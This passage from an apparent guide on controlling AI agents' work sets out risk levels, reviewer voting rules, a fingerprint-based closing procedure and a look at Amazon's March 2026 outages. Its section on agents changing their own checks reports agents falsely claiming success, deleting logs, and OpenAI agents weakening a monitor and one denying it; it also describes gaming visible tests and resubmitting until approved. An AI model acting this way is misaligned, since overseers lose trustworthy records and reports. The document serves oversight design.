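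If a careful review takes 20 minutes, a reviewer with two hours a day can do six. If agents finish 30 outputs a day and all of them go to this reviewer, each gets four minutes. The team then has to find four more reviewers, make the outputs quicker to review, or choose which six a person should see. Splitting one large change into five small ones doesn't reduce the total reading, but it may let a person understand each part and reject one without rejecting the rest.

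The team can check whether people are still paying attention with the planted defects it already needs for measuring model reviewers, and with the record of people's decisions. If 5% of outputs are defective and a reviewer catches 60% of those, the chance of 200 approvals in a row is about 0.2%. A reviewer who has rejected nothing in 200 decisions has probably stopped reviewing, unless the agent has improved.

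Planted cases also let the team tell reviewers immediately whether they were right, which may itself help. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, instant feedback and a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42% in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, so people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment tested feedback and the bonus together, so feedback alone may have a smaller effect.

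### Every change or a chosen few

Some people want a person to vouch for every change. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves it is adequate. They are concerned with AI research, where a flaw in one system can pass into the next. They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. People who stop reading ordinary changes may eventually lose the ability to judge important ones.

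Others propose that people set the goals and review only exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues call this stage managing by exception. They quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic already works this way and is moving towards a stage where agents start most of the work themselves. Although He and colleagues do not go that far, they advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and to monitor which code people no longer read.

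The disagreement depends largely on whether people asked to approve everything would read it. The evidence on silent approvals, hospital double-checks and approval fatigue at permission prompts suggests that many would not. Requiring a signature on every change can therefore result in little review, even when every signature is collected. However, none of these studies compared the two policies directly, and the stable revert rate at He and colleagues' company is only weak evidence that less human review is safe.

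A small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it without AI assistance, and a failure halts any release that depends on that work. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried these audits in practice. The two sides are also closer than they seem, since the proposal requires people to understand all the work but tests them on only part of it.

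A team that inspects one output in ten at random will miss nine in ten isolated defects. That may be tolerable if the team can reverse them, but not if one of them sends money to the wrong people. People can therefore reasonably review the plan and a random sample of results when the work is routine, reversible and covered by good machine checks. A person should examine every irreversible step and any change whose risk nobody else has the authority to accept.

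Teams should write this division down, because individual habits vary widely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. Without a common rule, whether a person checks a security change may depend more on which developer started the agent than on the change itself.

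## What to require before an unattended task is closed

A team can settle most of these questions before an agent starts work. The full set of checks would be too slow and expensive to run on every task, so the number and depth of checks should depend on how much harm an undetected defect could do. The agent should never close its own task, because agents often report success when they have failed.

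### Three levels of risk

The levels below are a recommendation. Separate studies support most of the requirements, but none tested the whole set, and the boundaries between levels are a matter of judgement.

A task's starting level depends on how easily somebody can undo the result and how far its effects reach. If these two factors point to different levels, the higher one applies.

| | Low | Medium | High |
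|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing the result | Takes minutes, from a saved copy | Takes hours of work or interrupts a service | Nobody can do it fully |
| Who a defect can affect before somebody undoes it | The person who asked, or one team | Several teams | Customers, or anyone whose money, personal data or security is at stake |
| Example | A new chart in a team's own spreadsheet | A change to a booking tool that a whole company uses | A batch of refunds |

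If programs can't test the most important acceptance criteria, the task moves up one risk level, because more then depends on the reviewers. A market summary for one colleague starts at low risk but moves to medium, since no program can test whether its conclusions follow from its sources.

A team can sometimes lower a task's risk level by changing what happens after the task. In the country-code example, somebody can restore the column from a saved copy but can't recall an invoice sent with the wrong country. The update is high-risk if the shop sends invoices automatically every hour. Holding new invoices for a day so that staff can check them would lower the risk to medium, because most mistakes would reach only the staff.

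Whoever writes the specification should set the level. If the comparison with the earlier state shows that the agent touched something riskier than planned, such as login code, a program should raise the level.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine checks | Test every criterion that a program can test, and compare the state before and after | Add tests that the agent could not see | Add a release to a small group first, and a rehearsed way to undo the change where one exists |
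| Report check | Check the claims that somebody will act on | Check every claim | Check every claim, and rerun the tests behind the most important ones |
| Reviewers | One inexpensive model in a fresh session | One model about as capable as the agent, in a fresh session | Two, with different evidence |
| Voting rule | An objection blocks the work if it names an unmet criterion or includes a failing case | Any objection blocks the work until a check settles it | Either reviewer can block the work, and only evidence can lift the block |
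| Human decision | A person audits a random sample | A person also answers questions about what the task was meant to achieve | A named person with the authority to accept the risk approves each task |

Machine checks apply at every risk level because they take little effort to run and don't depend on anyone's opinion. The comparison catches unwanted changes that a test of the intended result would miss. Hidden tests are needed because an agent may tailor its output to tests it can see. They start at medium risk because writing them for every small task could take longer than the task itself. High-risk work also needs a limited release and a way to undo it, since some defects will pass every check and these measures limit how many people those defects harm.

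For low-risk tasks, the report check can skip details that nobody uses, because an error in them does little harm. At medium risk and above, other people and agents are likely to build on the report, so every claim needs checking. High-risk tasks also need the important tests rerun, because a test record can be accurate even when the test was run on the wrong version.

An inexpensive reviewer is enough for low-risk work, since the smallest model in Shen and colleagues' experiment rejected nearly as many wrong patches as the largest. Medium-risk work needs a reviewer about as capable as the agent, because a weaker one may misunderstand the problem or object to sound work. High-risk work needs two reviewers who see different evidence, because reviewers who see the same material tend to miss the same defects.

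The voting rule should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. On low-risk work, sending a task back needlessly may do as much harm as the defect would, so an objection should need some support before it blocks closure. A defect in medium-risk work does more harm, so even a vague objection is worth checking. In the earlier comparison of voting rules, giving each reviewer a veto led to the least total harm when a missed defect was counted as 20 times as harmful as a needless delay.

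People review few tasks at the lower risk levels so that they have time for the tasks that need human review. A random sample is enough to reveal a widespread problem in low-risk work. Questions about what somebody wanted have to go to a person because reviewers can't settle them by voting. At high risk, a person has to accept the chance of harm on behalf of others because a model has no authority to do so.

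### Comparison with published guidance

Three published guides support the general approach, and all of them call for human approval of the most serious actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses impact and reversibility to decide whether an agent may act alone, may act while notifying an operator, or must wait for a person's approval. In the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, risk depends on what the agent can do, whether its actions are reversible and how independently it works.

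Those criteria don't include how well automated tests can check the result, perhaps because the guides deal mainly with actions. This matters a great deal for finished work, since a programming task with good tests needs less review than a report with none.

The guides differ most on medium risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both the agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. The table requires only one reviewer at medium risk, because a second model often repeats the first one's errors and the money is probably better spent on improving the tests. AWS asks for less than the table, letting a medium-risk action go ahead while an operator is notified. That may be enough for an action the operator can quickly reverse, but if the operator doesn't read the message, nobody has judged the work.

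Recommendations also differ on what reviewers should see. AWS would give them the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, its likely impact and the history of the run. GitLab, which makes software for managing code, recommends using a separate model, or at least a separate session, that cannot see the author's reasoning. The evidence described earlier favours GitLab's approach for the first verdict. A different reviewer can use the reasoning when checking the report.

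The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive, which would rule out the table's high-risk column. A team that follows this advice still needs the risk levels so that it notices when a task is no longer low-risk.

### The closing procedure

1. The agent proposes completion. A program saves the output and calculates its *fingerprint*, a short code that changes if anything in the contents changes. The agent has no permission to close the task.
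2. Fixed checks run on the saved version, cheapest first. If one fails, the work goes back to the agent with the name of the unmet criterion, but without the details of any hidden test.
3. A model or person compares the report with the record. The agent has to correct any claim that the record contradicts, and a claim without enough evidence gets a new check. If only the report is wrong, the output can stay as it is.
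4. An independent reviewer judges the output against the request and the acceptance criteria, without seeing the agent's report or the results of step 3. A rejection must name the criterion and, if possible, include a failing case.
5. High-risk work goes to a second reviewer, who has other evidence and doesn't know the first verdict.
6. High-risk work then goes to a person, who forms a view before reading the reviewers' open questions.
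7. A program stores every verdict with the fingerprint of the version reviewed. It closes the task only if all the required verdicts are there and the version about to go out has the same fingerprint.

When a task calls for an irreversible action, the agent should only prepare it, for example by listing the refunds to be paid. A separate program makes the payments after step 7. Otherwise, the procedure would check the payments only after they had been made.

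AWS recommends recording each reviewer's identity, reasons and time of decision. Without the fingerprint, those details don't show which version the reviewer approved. The entry should also include the versions of the checks and of the reviewer's instructions, because changing either can alter the error rates.

In the country-code example, suppose invoices go out every hour, so the task is high-risk. The agent has run its script on a copy of the table, and the stored entry might look like this:

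| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Fingerprints of the script and of the copy after the run |
| Machine checks | First version of the three queries, with results of 0, 412 and 0 |
| Report | The record supports every claim |
| First reviewer | Approves |
| Second reviewer | Also had the customers' postal addresses. Rejects, because nine of them live in Ukraine |
| Person | The shop's data manager. Sends the task back, with "UA" as the correct code for the nine |

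A majority of the reviews and checks in this entry are favourable, but the task stays open.

### A worked example with 1,000 tasks

Suppose agents submit 1,000 tasks as complete and 200 of the outputs are defective. The machine checks catch 100 of these and reject no sound work. The reviewer catches 40 of the remaining 100 and sends back 80 of the 800 sound outputs.

| Stage | Defective | Sound | Share defective |
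|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent proposes completion | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| The output passes the machine checks | 100 | 800 | 11.1% |
| The reviewer approves | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |

Of the 780 accepted tasks, 60 are defective. The reviewer catches 40 other defects but also sends 80 good outputs back to agents. Ignoring the resources it uses, the review is worthwhile if a missed defect does more than twice as much harm as a needless return.

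A detection rate measured on all kinds of defects would have been too optimistic, for the reason given earlier. Suppose the reviewer would also have found 80 of the 100 defects that the machine checks catch. The overall detection rate would then be 120 out of 200, or 60%. Using that rate, the team would expect only 40 defects to escape and 5.3% of accepted tasks to be defective.

If a missed defect does 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, the limit from the earlier section on weighting verdicts is about 5%, so a 7.7% risk is too high. A second reviewer who flags 10% of sound work would have to find at least 28 of the 60 remaining defects to bring the risk below that limit.

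Better machine checks might be easier. If new checks caught half of the 100 defects before they reached the reviewer, and the reviewer still found 40% of the rest, 30 of 750 accepted tasks would be defective, or 4.0%. The new checks might catch mainly the easier defects, but even if the reviewer then found only 30% of the rest, the share would be 4.6%. Both figures assume that the new checks reject no sound work, which a team should test before relying on the checks.

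### When the agent can change its own checks

A passed check is not reliable evidence if the agent could have rewritten the check. An agent can destroy evidence without intending harm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an update agent that is asked to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, which removes the evidence of what happened on those devices. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during coding tasks and that one had then wrongly denied it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

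The agent's account should therefore not have permission to change the acceptance criteria, the checks, the reviewer's instructions or the record. The checks should run from a saved copy, and a program should verify that copy's fingerprint each time. The Australian agency also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

Some tasks require a change to the checks, for example when an old test expects behaviour that the user no longer wants. The agent can propose the new test as a separate task, and somebody else can approve it before anyone uses it to judge the output.

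A disabled monitor raises no alarms, so a run it failed to watch can look like a run without problems. The program that closes the task should require a signal from each monitor that it was working throughout the run, and treat a missing signal as a failed check. If the agent tried to alter a check or the record, the task should stop and go to a person, because the checks it passed earlier can no longer be relied on.

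### Resubmitting until somebody approves

The 7.7% in the worked example covers first submissions only. If the agents resubmitted all 120 outputs the reviewer sent back, unchanged, and a fresh session judged them at the same error rates, it would approve 24 of the 40 defective outputs and 72 of the 80 sound ones. The team would then have accepted 876 tasks, of which 84 (9.6%) were defective.

A much stricter reviewer has the same weakness. If each review has a probability *a* of wrongly approving a defective output, the chance of at least one approval in *k* independent tries is:

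1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

If *a* is 10%, the chance of at least one wrong approval in five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The true figure will usually be lower, because repeated reviews by one model aren't fully independent, and the model may miss a defect every time or catch it every time. But fresh sessions of the same model often find different errors, so a second session could easily approve what the first rejected.

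This can also happen when software automatically returns rejected work for another attempt and the agent changes little before resubmitting, even if the agent isn't looking for a lenient reviewer.

Agents should be allowed to resubmit returned tasks, because many need only a small repair. However, a program should refuse any version whose fingerprint matches a rejected one. The agent could get around this by changing a single space, so each finding also has to stay open until a change or new evidence addresses it. A fresh reviewer can judge the new version without seeing the old verdicts, while a separate check covers the open findings. With a limit of three submissions, the chance of a wrongful approval in the strict reviewer's case would be at most 27%, even without the list of findings.

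### Changes after approval

An approval covers only the version the reviewer saw. In the country-code example, the data manager wants nine customers to have "UA". The agent changes the script, and the query that should have returned 412 now has to return 403. The first reviewer approved the old script, and the new script would fail the old check. Somebody other than the agent has to revise the specification, and the whole procedure has to run again.

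Small edits should be rechecked too, because even a well-meant edit can break working code, as Xiang and colleagues found. Rerunning the machine checks and one model review usually takes less effort than deciding whether an edit is small enough to skip them. A person who approved the earlier version can start with what changed.

The things an approved output depends on may also change before release, even if the output itself does not. Another developer may alter a function it uses, or new customers may be added to the table. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of a similar problem with permissions, where a system checks an agent's access once at start-up and keeps relying on the result after circumstances change. The machine checks should therefore run again just before release, and an approval should expire if something the output depends on has changed.

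### When a reviewer does not answer

A reviewing model may crash or run out of time, and a human reviewer may be on holiday. If the software then closes the task by default, it counts the missing review as approval.

Suppose the reviewer in the worked example gives no answer on 90 of the 900 outputs and the software approves them. If the failures are random, the share of accepted tasks with a defect rises only from 7.7% to 8.1%. But reviewers probably run out of time more often on long and complicated outputs. If 30 of those 90 are defective and the reviewer's error rates on the other outputs stay the same, the share rises to 9.0%.

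If a reviewer returns no verdict, the task should stay open. The program can retry the same reviewer once, then try another, then notify a person. AWS similarly recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, and monitoring the length of the queue. For finished work, the safe default is usually to hold it.

Waiting can also do harm, for example when the task is to fix a security flaw that attackers are already using. GitLab describes a company whose AI review system includes a "break glass" override that lets a person release a change in an emergency. Only a short list of people should be able to use such an override. Each use should go into the record, and the skipped reviews should follow as soon as possible.

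### When to hand over to a person

More attempts don't always help, and each one gives a defective output another chance to pass. The agent should stop and hand the task to a person when:

- the third submission fails;
- the same criterion fails twice although the agent received an explanation;
- the reviewer's objection depends on what a criterion means;
- the agent has used up its budget or tried to change a check, its own permissions or the record;
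- no reviewer has answered within the time limit.

GitLab suggests asking whether the agent lacked information or can't yet do the work. If it lacked information, a person can supply it and start a new run. If it can't do the work, someone else has to, and tasks of that kind should keep a human checkpoint until a better model is available.

The person needs the latest version, the unmet criteria and a list of what the agent has already changed. That list matters most if the agent stopped halfway, because somebody may have to undo part of the work before anyone can use the system again.

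### The Amazon outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website failed several times in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents. In the longest, customers couldn't pay, see prices or open their accounts for six hours.

Accounts of the cause differ. According to the Financial Times, an internal document named AI-assisted changes as one factor in a series of incidents, but that mention was deleted before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and says its systems let the engineer's mistake have a wider effect than it should have.

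If Amazon's account is right, the closing procedure might not have stopped this incident. The agent gave advice and a person made the change, so the procedure would have applied only if the team had treated the advice as an output to review. Even then, a checker comparing the advice with the record might have found the wiki page and marked the advice as supported, unless they asked whether the page was still current. A reviewer who relied on the same page would probably have made the same mistake, and the person who made the change did follow the advice. A second reviewer with access to the live system would have had a better chance of noticing the error. Releasing the change to a small group first could have limited the damage even if nobody had noticed.

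At the time, Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says the outage followed a change made outside the formal approval process. If so, preventing it would have required the deployment system to refuse any version without a matching set of stored verdicts, not a longer list of required reviews. This is why step 7 has a program decide whether a version can be deployed.

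NDTV also reports that Amazon then required two reviews for changes to about 335 critical systems for 90 days. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both could be true if the rule applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved.
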